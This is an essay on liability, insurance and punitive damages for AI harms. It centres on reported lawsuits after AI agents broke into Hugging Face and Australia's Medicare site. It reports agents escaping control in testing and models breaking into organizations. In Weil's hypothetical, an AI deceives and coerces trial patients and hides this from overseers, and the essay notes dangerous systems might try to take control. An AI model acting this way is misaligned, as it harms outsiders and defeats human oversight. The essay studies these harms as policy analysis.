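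The directive is much narrower in the losses it covers. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost or corrupted data. They can't claim for property they use only for work, or for purely financial loss or a breach of privacy alone. Someone whose AI agent pays their rent to a stranger would have to rely on other law, such as contract law. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used the directive.

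It also isn't strict liability in the economist's sense, because developers are liable only if the product is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Countries can exempt developers from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer that expands after a safety gain will pay for more of the added harm than it would in the United States, but not for harm from a system that was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

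The Australian government intends to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a proposed regulator that could impose "significant penalties", and a possible new crime of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm. A company would commit the crime only if it had not taken reasonable steps, so here too, a company that took those steps would not pay more for operating at a larger scale.

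### Who paid for the 2026 break-ins

Hugging Face had a strong claim in some respects, because it knew what had happened and who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for computing power worth $100 million to develop better cyber defenses, but he ruled out going to court. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report on his CNN interview, quotes him as saying that a company of about 200 people has neither the resources nor the desire for long lawsuits against the largest AI developers. He said only that talks about the computing power were going well, and no payment seems to have become public by December.

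LASST isn't seeking damages either. It asked the court to bar OpenAI from breaking into other people's computers, and accused the company of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". OpenAI told CNBC that the suit was "completely without merit". If LASST wins, OpenAI might have to spend more on containment, but Hugging Face would still bear its own losses.

State governments have gone further. A coalition of attorneys general demanded answers about the attack in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On November 16, California sued OpenAI for endangering the public and misleading people about its safety practices. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging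 Face hack*.

California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 of these incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. Counting each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack separately would make it $3.5 million for that attack alone, and neither amount is based on what the victims lost.

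California also wants OpenAI to return money it gained unfairly and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. This could cost OpenAI much more, though it would be difficult to determine how much profit came from a test. The case was still at an early stage in mid-November, and no court had ruled on it.

Australia's taxpayers bore the cost of the Medicare break-in. The government closed the website, moved the data to more secure systems and set up a taskforce. It found no sign that the agent had accessed personal information, and Albanese called the direct effects minor. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI was not expected to face consequences, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

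Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. When LASST sued OpenAI two months later, CNBC described the case as apparently the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. That suggests none of the three organizations had publicly sued Anthropic by then, and there seems to have been no settlement or fine since.

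The legal φ for these break-ins was therefore about zero by December 2026, as far as the public record shows. The companies bore other costs. OpenAI paused training, investigated its models' activity, strengthened its safeguards and now has to defend itself in court. Those costs may well discourage another break-in more than paying for Hugging Face's losses would have. But they depend on how alarming an incident looks, so a developer has much less reason to worry about many small harms that never make the news.

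Harm to users of ordinary products has produced more claims. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they blame on ChatGPT, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement to commit suicide, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Canadian province of British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

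### When insurance passes the cost back

A developer with liability insurance pays premiums instead of most damages. If the premium matches the harm the developer is expected to cause, the developer still bears the full cost. If not, insurance gives it less reason to avoid harm, which economists call moral hazard.

Suppose the developer of the bill-paying agent is liable for all the harm it causes, and the confirmation step has already cut expected harm from $8 to $4 per customer. The table compares four insurance policies, ignoring the insurer's own costs.

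| Policy | Customers (millions) | Welfare ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed yearly premium, insurer pays all claims | 6 | 12 |
| Fixed yearly premium, developer pays a quarter of each claim | 5.5 | 13.75 |
| Premium of $4 per customer, insurer pays all claims | 4 | 16 |
| Premium of $8 per customer, because the insurer overlooks the confirmation step | 2 | 12 |

With a fixed premium, the developer expands as if harm cost it nothing. With a premium of $8, it stays too small, and it would never have paid for the confirmation step because the step saves it no money. The developer reaches the efficient scale only if the insurer bases the premium on both the number of customers and the safety of the agent.

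*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm overall, compared with liability and market pressure alone. Insurers can charge riskier companies more, leave them with part of each loss, monitor them, and refuse cover to those that don't meet safety standards. They can also pay for safety research. Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when these measures outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates.

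Insurance is most likely to make a company safer when something was already distorting the company's choices. Trout finds several such distortions among leading AI developers, including a race for market share, overconfident founders and safety research whose benefits spill over to rivals. Insurance makes less difference when accidents are small or harm a company's own customers, because customers already press the company to be careful. Trout sees the most potential for insurance in catastrophic accidents that harm third parties.

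But insurers may not do this work. Trout describes critics' examples of insurers that underpriced risk to win business, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. To avoid this, Trout proposes making the major AI developers insure against catastrophes with a single specialized insurer, ideally one they own together. The law would bar each developer from insuring itself through a company it alone owns. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject but did not fund the research.

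Trout mostly discusses care, arguing that insurers find it harder to assess than activity. This suggests that insurers could price offsetting by scale, since they can count a developer's users and charge for each one. Speed is harder to price because nobody has the claims records to show how much riskier an earlier release is.

Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026, and Trout notes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. An exclusion removes the moral hazard, so a liable developer that can afford the damages still has a φ of 1. But then nobody outside the company has a financial reason to check its safety work, and a small company may be unable to pay its victims.

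### Can strict liability leave victims worse off?

Many legal scholars think victims will rarely be able to prove that an AI developer was negligent, because nobody can see how the system reached its decision. They conclude that companies selling AI should be strictly liable. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) objects that they ignore the cost of compensating people through insurance.

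Many victims already have insurance, such as health insurance. If the developer becomes strictly liable, its insurer will often cover injuries that the victims' insurers cover too. Customers pay for both policies, through their own premiums and through the price of the product. Geistfeld argues that strict liability leaves them worse off if the added cost of insurance is greater than the benefit of a safer product.

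As an invented example, suppose an AI health assistant causes $4 of injuries per customer under negligence and $3 under strict liability. For every dollar of claims, health insurers spend 25 cents on running costs. Liability insurers spend a dollar, because lawyers argue over each case. Under negligence, only health insurers pay, so injuries and running costs total $5 per customer. Under strict liability, both insurers pay, so the total is $3 of injuries plus $0.75 and $3 of running costs, or $6.75. Customers are $1.75 worse off under strict liability, even though the assistant causes fewer dollars of injuries.

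The argument weakens if the developer's insurer reimburses the health insurer, because health premiums could then fall. The argument also leaves out scale. Under strict liability, the higher price would deter some customers who underestimate the danger, which adds to the safety benefit.

Geistfeld's point applies even less to strangers. Hugging Face does not pay more for ChatGPT when OpenAI becomes liable for break-ins, and in the example above a stranger would gain from the lower risk without sharing the cost. The point is therefore a stronger reason to limit customers' compensation than to limit everyone's.

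The problem of duplicate cover also concerns who receives the money more than who pays it. If developers paid the state instead of their victims, as Shavell proposes, this would avoid duplicate cover without lowering φ, but uninsured victims would get nothing.

### Ordinary harms and the six tests

The table applies the tests to some ordinary harms, mostly under current US law. The entries are judgments about typical cases. Leading developers could usually pay for harms of this size, but catastrophic damage could exceed what any of them could pay, and Friedman (2025) points out in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that victims would absorb the rest. The table leaves out harms with no identifiable victim to bring a claim.

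Customers' financial losses are easy to notice and value, but contracts usually leave them with the customer. Developers could change those terms themselves. Cloud computing companies already promise to cover their customers' losses from some low-risk uses, and Hyperdimensional suggests that AI developers could do the same, with less generous terms for a hospital than for a florist. As one reader of the essay objected, this doesn't help an injured stranger, who has no contract with the developer.

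| Harm | Noticed | Traced to developer | Recognized by law | Valued in full | Within means | Court and claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays the wrong person | Yes | Usually | Rarely, because of the contract | Yes, if the law recognizes it | Yes | Often too small to sue over |
| Agent leaks a customer's records | Often not | Hard | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes | Mostly group claims |
| Faulty AI-written code shuts down a business | Yes | Hard, if staff edited the code | Rarely, because of the contract | Partly | Yes | Yes |
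| Scan-reading system misses a tumor | Often late | Partly, since doctors share the blame | Yes, if the system was defective | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot encourages a suicide | Yes, but its role may stay hidden | Disputed | Courts are deciding | No, because money can't replace a life | Yes | Yes |
| Agent breaks into a stranger's computers | Sometimes only if the developer reports it | Yes, if the developer admits it | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Victim may not want to sue |

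## Which diffuse or unpriced harms would still fall on others?

Suppose an AI assistant gives slightly bad advice about heating, which costs each of 10 million households $3 a year. The total is $30 million a year, but nobody goes to court over $3, so the developer pays nothing even under strict liability. The households could sue as a group, but they would have to show that the advice raised their bills, and a cold winter would also raise bills. If several companies' assistants gave similar advice, a household that had used three of them couldn't tell which one was to blame.

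Unpaid harm like this changes the value of offsetting. In the bill-paying agent example, the developer pays in full for botched payments. A confirmation step cuts that harm from $8 to $4 per customer, the developer grows from two to four million customers, and welfare rises by $12 million, of which $4 million comes from the growth. Suppose the agent also causes d dollars of diffuse harm per customer that nobody can claim for. The confirmation step doesn't reduce this harm, and the two million new customers add 2d million dollars of it. The growth therefore lowers welfare if d is above $2, and society would have been better off without the confirmation step if d is above $6.

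Gaining customers does not increase the diffuse harm if that harm is fixed however many customers there are, or if the new customers would otherwise have used a rival's agent that does the same harm.

### Losses that work through prices

Some losses that look like unpaid harm are matched by equal gains to other people. If AI lowers the price of translating a document from $50 to $40, a translator who does 1,000 documents a year loses $10,000 and her customers save $10,000. People who would never have paid $50 also start ordering translations, a gain that costs nobody anything. Economists call the translator's loss a pecuniary externality because it reaches her only through prices. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, the hospital's loss is a real externality because no one else gains an equal amount.

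If the developer had to pay for the translator's lost income without collecting what her customers save, it would be too cautious. Society may still want to compensate her out of fairness, and it could use taxes to do so.

That textbook answer assumes that people can insure themselves fully. *The Welfare Economics of Moral Hazard* (Arnott and Stiglitz, 1990) shows that it usually fails when they can't. Insurers can't observe how careful their customers are, so they leave them with part of every loss to encourage care. Prices then affect how much care people take, as well as how money is distributed.

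In Arnott and Stiglitz's example, some people have to drive to work, and others stay at home and live off the profits of repair shops. Repairs cost more when there are more accidents. In the textbook case, this would only move money from drivers to shop owners, but here it also leaves drivers with too little insurance. Each insurer limits its cover for fear of making its own customers careless. It overlooks that if all insurers offered more, accidents would rise, repairs would become more expensive, and drivers would bear some of the extra cost themselves, which would make them more careful again. An ideal government could make drivers better off while leaving the shop owners' income unchanged. Arnott and Stiglitz add that real governments are not ideal, and that the case for acting depends on measuring both the losses and the cost of intervening.

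Workers face a similar gap, because hardly anyone can buy full insurance against losing a career. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) studies displaced workers who are slow to find new kinds of work and can borrow only a little. Firms ignore the income these workers lose to automation early in the transition, when they can't borrow enough to make up for it.

Suppose a translator who earns $40,000 loses $30,000 of it during a year of retraining. If she can borrow without interest, she can spread the loss by spending $3,000 less each year for ten years. If she can't, she has to live on $10,000 that year. On the common assumption that halving someone's spending hurts them equally however much they spent before, the loss hurts her almost 1.8 times as much when she can't borrow. Her former customers save the same amount either way, so nobody gains from the extra hardship.

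Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government should slow automation even if it has no preference for redistribution. In the quantitative version of their model, the best policy raises welfare by 4 percent, and slowing automation is still worthwhile when social insurance is generous. The harm to displaced workers probably depends more on the speed of automation than on its eventual scale. If the same jobs disappear over 20 years rather than 3, many of the workers will have retired or changed jobs anyway, and most of the remaining loss is a transfer, matched by other people's gains.

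### Skills that people stop practicing

People who let AI do their work may lose the ability to do it themselves. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) cites reports that this happened to experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine patients with a camera, after they used AI routinely. A user can weigh her own loss of skill against the convenience, but that loss also harms the trainees she would have taught and everyone who needs her when the AI fails.

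Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models a group's ability to handle unfamiliar problems as a stock, z, between 0 and 1. People build it up by exploring, which means diagnosing problems and testing alternatives for themselves. If AI use is a (from 0 to 1), the amount of exploring in his main example is s = 0.85 − 0.6a, and the stock changes at the rate

4sz²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z.

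The first term is the ability people gain by exploring, and the second is what they forget. The z² means that a group with little ability left rebuilds it slowly, because it has lost its mentors and routines. The table shows where the stock settles in this example. If the stock falls below the tipping point, it drifts down to zero.

| AI use a | Exploring s | Ability settles at | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
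| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Above 0.583 | Below 0.5 | 0 | None |

Returning to moderate use may therefore not be enough for ability to recover. If heavy use has driven ability down to 0.2 and people then cut their AI use to 0.5, ability keeps falling. It would recover if they gave up AI altogether, but a group that had fallen below 0.05 would also need retraining.

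Battu assumes that users value their future ability, but less than society does. In his numerical illustration, society gives it about 17 times as much weight. Solving his equations gives a best level of AI use for society of about 0.47, but users choose 1, which means using AI for everything, and their ability collapses. Total value to society is 0.53 without AI, 1.20 at the best level and 1.04 at full use. Full use is still much better than none, but it gives society about an eighth less value than the best level.

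These numbers are Battu's illustration. The collapse depends on weak skills being harder to rebuild. If people with little ability left relearned quickly, the stock would recover smoothly. The result also reverses if AI leads people to explore more, for example by asking a doctor for her own diagnosis before showing its answer.

More accurate AI can erode shared knowledge even if nobody new adopts it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) starts from the fact that someone who works out a problem for herself also adds a little to what her community knows. An AI agent that gives her good advice about her own situation saves her the effort, but the community loses her contribution, and she has no reason to take that loss into account. In the model, if people's effort responds strongly enough and the advice is accurate enough, shared knowledge eventually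 disappears. Welfare is highest at an intermediate level of accuracy. A developer that makes its assistant more accurate could therefore leave people worse off in the long run even if it doesn't increase its own scale, because users offset the improvement by making less effort themselves.

Some evidence supports the mechanism. Acemoglu and colleagues point to falling activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and to less reading and writing on Wikipedia in areas that ChatGPT covers well. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, cites a 25 percent decline in knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, but calls the evidence partial and thinks catastrophe is not guaranteed. The decline on Stack Overflow could also mean that people have stopped asking easy questions there.

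Critics also doubt that the loss would feed on itself. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in the model don't overlap, which leaves out older people who pass on what they know. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), original work earns more as AI-assisted work becomes more alike, and this discourages further adoption. The effect is weaker when people's skills differ, and the population may then split into experts and people who depend on AI. According to *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, a population that relies on AI returns to independent work only if someone who gives up AI relearns fast enough to keep working without it.

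This harm grows with the number of users, since each one who stops practicing adds to it. Speed matters less in Battu's model, where a faster rise in AI use makes people lose ability sooner but doesn't change the level they end up at. Faster adoption would do more damage if schools and hospitals needed the time to set up protected practice.

### Work that nobody checks

A company that uses AI agents has to decide how much of their work to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, write the harm from unchecked work as

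(1 − τ)(1 − s)L.

Here L is the amount of work the agents do, s is the share that people can verify, and τ measures how closely the agents follow human intentions. The company pays for this harm at a rate ℓ, which Catalini and colleagues call the priced liability wedge. It includes any costs that reach the company through courts, insurers, disclosure rules or lost reputation. The company spends more on checking when ℓ is higher or its agents do more work, and less when the agents follow human intentions more closely. As ℓ falls toward zero, checking falls to the minimum.

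In an invented example, a company's agents do 1,000 tasks a month and get 100 wrong, and each uncaught mistake costs other people $1,000. Spending B thousand dollars on checks catches a fraction B/(1 + B) of the mistakes. The table shows what the company does if it minimizes its own costs, where φ is the share of the harm it pays for.

| Paid share φ | Monthly spending on checks | Mistakes that slip through |
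|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,000 | 10 |
| 0.25 | $4,000 | 20 |
| 0.04 | $1,000 | 50 |
| 0.01 or less | $0 | 100 |

Suppose φ is 0.25 and a better model halves the number of mistakes to 50. If the company kept spending $4,000 on checks, 10 mistakes would slip through, but it cuts its spending to about $2,500 and 14 do. This resembles crowding out, because the company does less safety work when the model's developer does more. If the company then doubles its tasks to 2,000, it again makes 100 mistakes, spends $4,000 and lets 20 through. Without the better model, doubling the tasks would have raised the number that slip through from 20 to 28, so the harm grows with scale even though the company checks more.

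Mistakes that surface late are the least likely to cost the company anything. Catalini and colleagues describe software that passes every test but hides a security flaw, and an AI tutor that keeps students happy by giving them the answers. Years may pass before anyone notices, and by then the company may have closed or nobody may be able to prove the cause. Releasing agents faster makes this harm worse if they take on long tasks before anyone has learned to check them. Checking also takes expertise, which people used to gain by doing the junior work that agents now do.

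Companies could use a second AI to check the first one's work. If the first gets 10 percent of tasks wrong and the second misses a tenth of those errors, only 1 percent of tasks end in an unnoticed mistake. But if both systems have the same blind spots, the figure could be close to 10 percent, and the company would believe it was checking thoroughly.

Catalini and colleagues only sketch this part of their theory and offer no data for it. They may also overstate the harm to outsiders, because the buyer of faulty work is often its main victim and can refuse to pay for work that nobody has checked. That protection fails when buyers can't tell whether work has been checked.

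### Harm from chains of agents

Suppose a hotel's AI agent asks a travel agency's agent to move a group booking, and the agency's agent instructs a third company's agent to change the rooms. A date is changed by mistake along the way, and 400 guests lose their rooms. Without a record of what happened, each company can blame the other two. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) proposes recording every handover between agents, from the original data to the final action. A court could use that record to find where the date changed.

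A record helps less when no agent made a mistake. Catalini and colleagues recall the "flash crash" of 2010. Each trading algorithm may have done what its owner wanted, but the algorithms reacted to one another and to one large sale, and buyers vanished from the US stock market within minutes.

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant. Suppose a supplier goes bankrupt if at least three of its five customers' agents cancel their orders on the same day, and all five do. If any one of them had not canceled, the other four would still have bankrupted the supplier, so each company can truthfully say it made no difference, and nobody pays. If exactly three had canceled, each would have been decisive. Charging all three the full loss would give each the right incentive, but together they would pay three times the harm. The payments could go to the state, as in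 Shavell's proposal for cases where injurers and victims both affect the risk.

A simpler solution is to divide the bill by each developer's share of the agents. But if harm comes from interactions between agents, each developer would pay for only part of the harm it adds, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 20 can form 190. Suppose total harm grows with the square of the number of agents, and ten equal developers split the bill. If one developer increases its own agents by 1 percent, total harm rises by about 0.2 percent, but that developer's bill rises by only 0.11 percent of the total. It pays for about 55 percent of the harm it adds, even though the developers together pay for all of the harm. With many small developers, the figure approaches 50 percent.

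Harm from interactions between agents grows faster than the number of agents, and a developer that uses a safety gain to deploy more of them also increases the risk from other developers' agents. Faster deployment makes this harm worse if agents start dealing with one another before their owners have agreed on a common record.

### Harm across borders

A victim in another country first has to find out which court will hear the case and whose law applies. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He never sued, though he knew what had happened and who had made the chatbot. Tran also imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, patients may have a fairly clear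 claim against the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American one owes them anything.

Even a victim who wins may receive much less than they would for the same injury in the developer's home country. Insurance could fill the gap, but Tran notes that relying on it would favor countries with well-developed insurance markets. Tran considers compensation schemes for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents as possible models, and asks why taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that may not provide a comparable public good.

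When harms are diffuse or unpriced, expansion can do more damage than offsetting. Suppose the bill-paying agent's developer pays for 80 percent of the harm at home and 20 percent abroad, and demand is the same in both markets. When harm falls from $8 to $4 per customer, the developer grows from 2.8 to 4.4 million customers at home but only from 5.2 to 5.6 million abroad, where it paid for so little of the harm that its growth had hardly been limited. The unpaid harm abroad falls from about $33 million to $18 million. People abroad keep most of the safety gain, but they still bear about five times as much unpaid harm as people at home.

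Developers often release a system everywhere at once, so they choose one date based on the average of what they pay for harm across all their markets. If a safety gain makes an earlier release worthwhile for them, the system can also arrive earlier in countries where they pay almost nothing.

### Harms with no agreed price

Courts can put a price on a lost booking, but people disagree about whether some effects of AI are harmful. If an assistant moves voters toward a party, the party's supporters may call that a benefit, and the voters won't sue because they now agree with what they were told. This can happen without anyone intending it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Jakesch and others that writing with ChatGPT significantly affects people's opinions.

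The damage depends on how many people use the same system. Suppose 50 million voters use AI assistants, and each assistant moves one in 500 of its users toward the party it favors. If all the voters used the same assistant, it would move 100,000 votes in one direction. If they were split evenly among five assistants, three favoring one party and two the other, the net shift would be only 20,000.

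*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about learning, using a model of AI that combines information from many people. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. Several specialized systems, each trained on data about its own subject or community, improve learning in every setting the paper considers. Replacing them with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing. Speed and scale can therefore both harm public debate, though speed here means how often the AI updates, which a developer could reduce without delaying a release.

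Concentration of power depends on a developer's lead over its rivals. If a safety improvement lets every company expand equally, none gains power over the others, although the whole industry may gain power over everyone else. If only one company has the improvement, expanding can increase its power even if it pays for every accident.

Making developers pay for other harms could also concentrate power. Catalini and colleagues expect that if companies must take responsibility for their agents' work, the market will favor those with enough money to absorb large claims, and a few specialized firms may supply the checked work. Small developers that couldn't survive a large claim would leave the market, and customers would have fewer choices.

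## Can developers be charged in advance for catastrophe or extinction?

A developer rich enough to pay every ordinary claim still could not pay for a catastrophe. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and AI might help someone release a worse virus. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, about 8 percent of the pandemic's estimated cost.

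In practice OpenAI would cover much less. Few buyers would pay full price for a company that had just caused a pandemic, and it has no profits to draw on. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* (in Ukrainian). Insurers could add little, since Trout estimates they could feasibly cover about $20 billion in damages.

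Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court might order. Its φ falls as the possible loss grows. A company that can raise $1 trillion can pay all of a $1 trillion loss but only a tenth of a $10 trillion loss. Once a loss is large enough to bankrupt the company, it pays nothing more for a larger one.

After extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to pay. The developer's staff would die too, but their lives are a tiny part of the loss. Suppose a developer with 5,000 employees has a plan that carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, which is like assuming a person would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. At that rate, the risk to the developer's staff is valued at $50,000, and the risk to the world's 8 billion people at $80 billion.

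In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, supposes that the same gamble gives the developer a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion. That chance is worth an expected $50 billion, so the gamble is excellent for the developer and bad for the world.

### Billing a small accident for the large one

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) would make developers pay before a catastrophe, when the same conduct causes an accident small enough for a court to handle. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm.

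The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each patient would receive the $100,000 plus $20 million in punitive damages, which are damages beyond the patient's own loss. Weil reasons that the people who deployed the system presumably thought it was safe, so they could not have been sure that it would fail in such a limited way.

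The award must also be large enough to make up for the chance that no small accident happens, so that the developer pays the right amount on average. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $10 million. If there is a 1 percent chance of a smaller accident that brings the developer to court, the award has to be $1 billion, because 1 percent of $1 billion is $10 million. The clinical trial example doesn't include this adjustment. If the harm to patients had only a one-in-ten chance of happening, a $2 billion award would cost the developer $200 million on average, a tenth of the expected loss.

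Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula that can include the missing step. The punitive damages for one plaintiff are

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for, which is $10 million in the second example. CP is the plaintiff's loss, and CT is the total expected loss from accidents that courts can handle. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of accident is tied to the catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected harm to the plaintiff also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only a tenth. EA is the average of this measure over all accidents that courts can handle.

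Suppose the system could injure patients by deceiving them or by miscalculating a dose, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 million of harm. CT is then $100,000. If EP is 1 for deception and 0.2 for miscalculation, EA is 0.6. The formula gives punitive damages of about $833 million for injuries caused by deception and $167 million for those caused by miscalculation. The developer's expected payment is 1 percent of each, which adds up to the right total of $10 million.

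This works only if CT is the loss the developer should have expected beforehand. Weil suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done. In this example, that estimate would make the award for deception 50 times too small.

Awards of this size would also give victims a reason to sue. The prospect of a billion dollars might have persuaded Hugging Face to go to court. The drawback is that victims would receive money for harm that never happened. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* discusses a law that would put part of that money into an AI safety fund.

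### How far the law would have to change

US courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims could rarely prove against an AI developer. Constitutional due process rules also limit how far punitive damages can exceed the victim's own loss, and in the clinical trial example they are 200 times that loss. Weil told AXRP that courts are unlikely to make such a big change. He pointed out that they have not followed a much better-known proposal by Polinsky and Shavell, who argued that punitive damages should make up for cases in which the injurer escapes liability.

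Legislatures could change the rules before any accident, so that developers would know what to expect. But Weil says legislatures almost never make suing easier. He is more hopeful about AI because politicians considering a ban or a pause may find it less drastic to make developers pay for the risks they create.

The law would also have to put a value on death. In almost every US state, a dead person's estate can sue for what the person suffered before dying, and relatives can sue for what they lost, but nobody can sue for the value of the life to the person who lost it. If extinction were quick and painless, damages under these rules would be zero. Weil doubts that a court would apply them so literally, but he would like states to include the value of the lost life in damages.

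### Who would put a number on the risk?

Nobody knows how likely a given system is to cause a catastrophe. Weil suggests that specialists test the system. For each route to disaster, such as disabling a power grid, they would estimate the chance that the system could do it and the chance that it would if it could. If both are one in a thousand, that route adds a risk of one in a million. The sum of these risks is a minimum, since the testers will have missed some routes.

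Each side's experts would present their own estimates, and a jury would choose between them. Weil accepts that juries would often be wrong, but he thinks the scheme works as long as they are roughly right on average, because a developer responds to the amount it expects to pay. This holds only if the developer can pay whatever the jury awards. Suppose the right award is $1 billion, and juries choose $100 million half the time and $1.9 billion the other half. A company that can raise only $1 billion would pay $550 million on average.

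Weil also replies that any policy on AI risk depends on estimating that risk, and that a jury at least sees how the system failed. Regulators must decide earlier and also need to know which precautions work. However, a regulator can often use a rougher estimate. A $1 million containment test is worth requiring whether it prevents a loss of $10 million or $10 billion, but the right damages award would differ a thousandfold.

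The accident is evidence that the system was dangerous, but it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it. Weil wants the award to reflect the risk that a reasonable developer would have estimated before deployment. Jurors could use the accident as evidence of what the developer should have known, but they would have to avoid treating it as proof that disaster had been close.

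The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a fixed formula, in which damages rise steeply with the number of listed warning signs an accident shows. Developers could predict these awards more easily, but Weil finds the formula arbitrary and notes that many of the signs, such as whether a system improves itself, don't have a yes-or-no answer.

Experts also disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an extinction-level event. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median estimate was 5 percent and a tenth of the experts said 25 percent or more. These estimates cover all AI, while a jury would have to judge a single system, but experts would probably disagree about that too.

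If extinction is valued at 8 billion lives of $10 million each, its risk is one in a million, and the chance of a small accident is 1 percent, the award is $8 trillion, which no company can pay. If the jury instead believes an expert who puts the extinction risk at one in a billion, the award falls to $8 billion, which OpenAI could probably survive.

Some developers may not believe in the danger. They would still have to worry about a jury that did, but they might not expect an accident that would take them to court. In the interview, Weil answers that compulsory insurance would bring in a more cautious company, the insurer. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, accepts that insurance doesn't solve the problem for the most extreme risks. An insurer couldn't pay for a huge catastrophe either, so its premium is unlikely to reflect one. It would still have to charge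 for awards after smaller accidents, up to the limit of its cover.

### When the small accident never comes

A system capable of causing a catastrophe may be able to avoid small, visible accidents until then. Weil acknowledges that his proposal works badly if such accidents are unlikely. He expects some anyway, because a dangerous system might have narrow goals and not mind getting caught, or might try to take control and fail. The rule would influence developers as long as they expected accidents, so in the best case they would be careful enough that nobody ever collects an award.

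A developer could also prevent small accidents while ignoring the risk of catastrophe. Suppose it cuts the chance of an accident from 1 to 0.5 percent without making a catastrophe any less likely. If juries apply the formula correctly, the award doubles, so on average the developer saves nothing on punitive damages. Weil still worries about this, so he wants the award to depend heavily on how closely the accident is tied to the catastrophe.

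That safeguard fails once the award exceeds what the developer can pay. The table shows a developer that can raise $1.25 trillion and whose system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, an expected loss of $80 billion.

| Chance of a small accident | Award needed | Award the developer can pay | Expected payment | Paid share φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $800 billion | $800 billion | $80 billion | 1 |
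| 1% | $8 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $12.5 billion | 0.16 |
| 0.1% | $80 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $1.25 billion | 0.016 |
| 0 | None possible | $0 | $0 | 0 |

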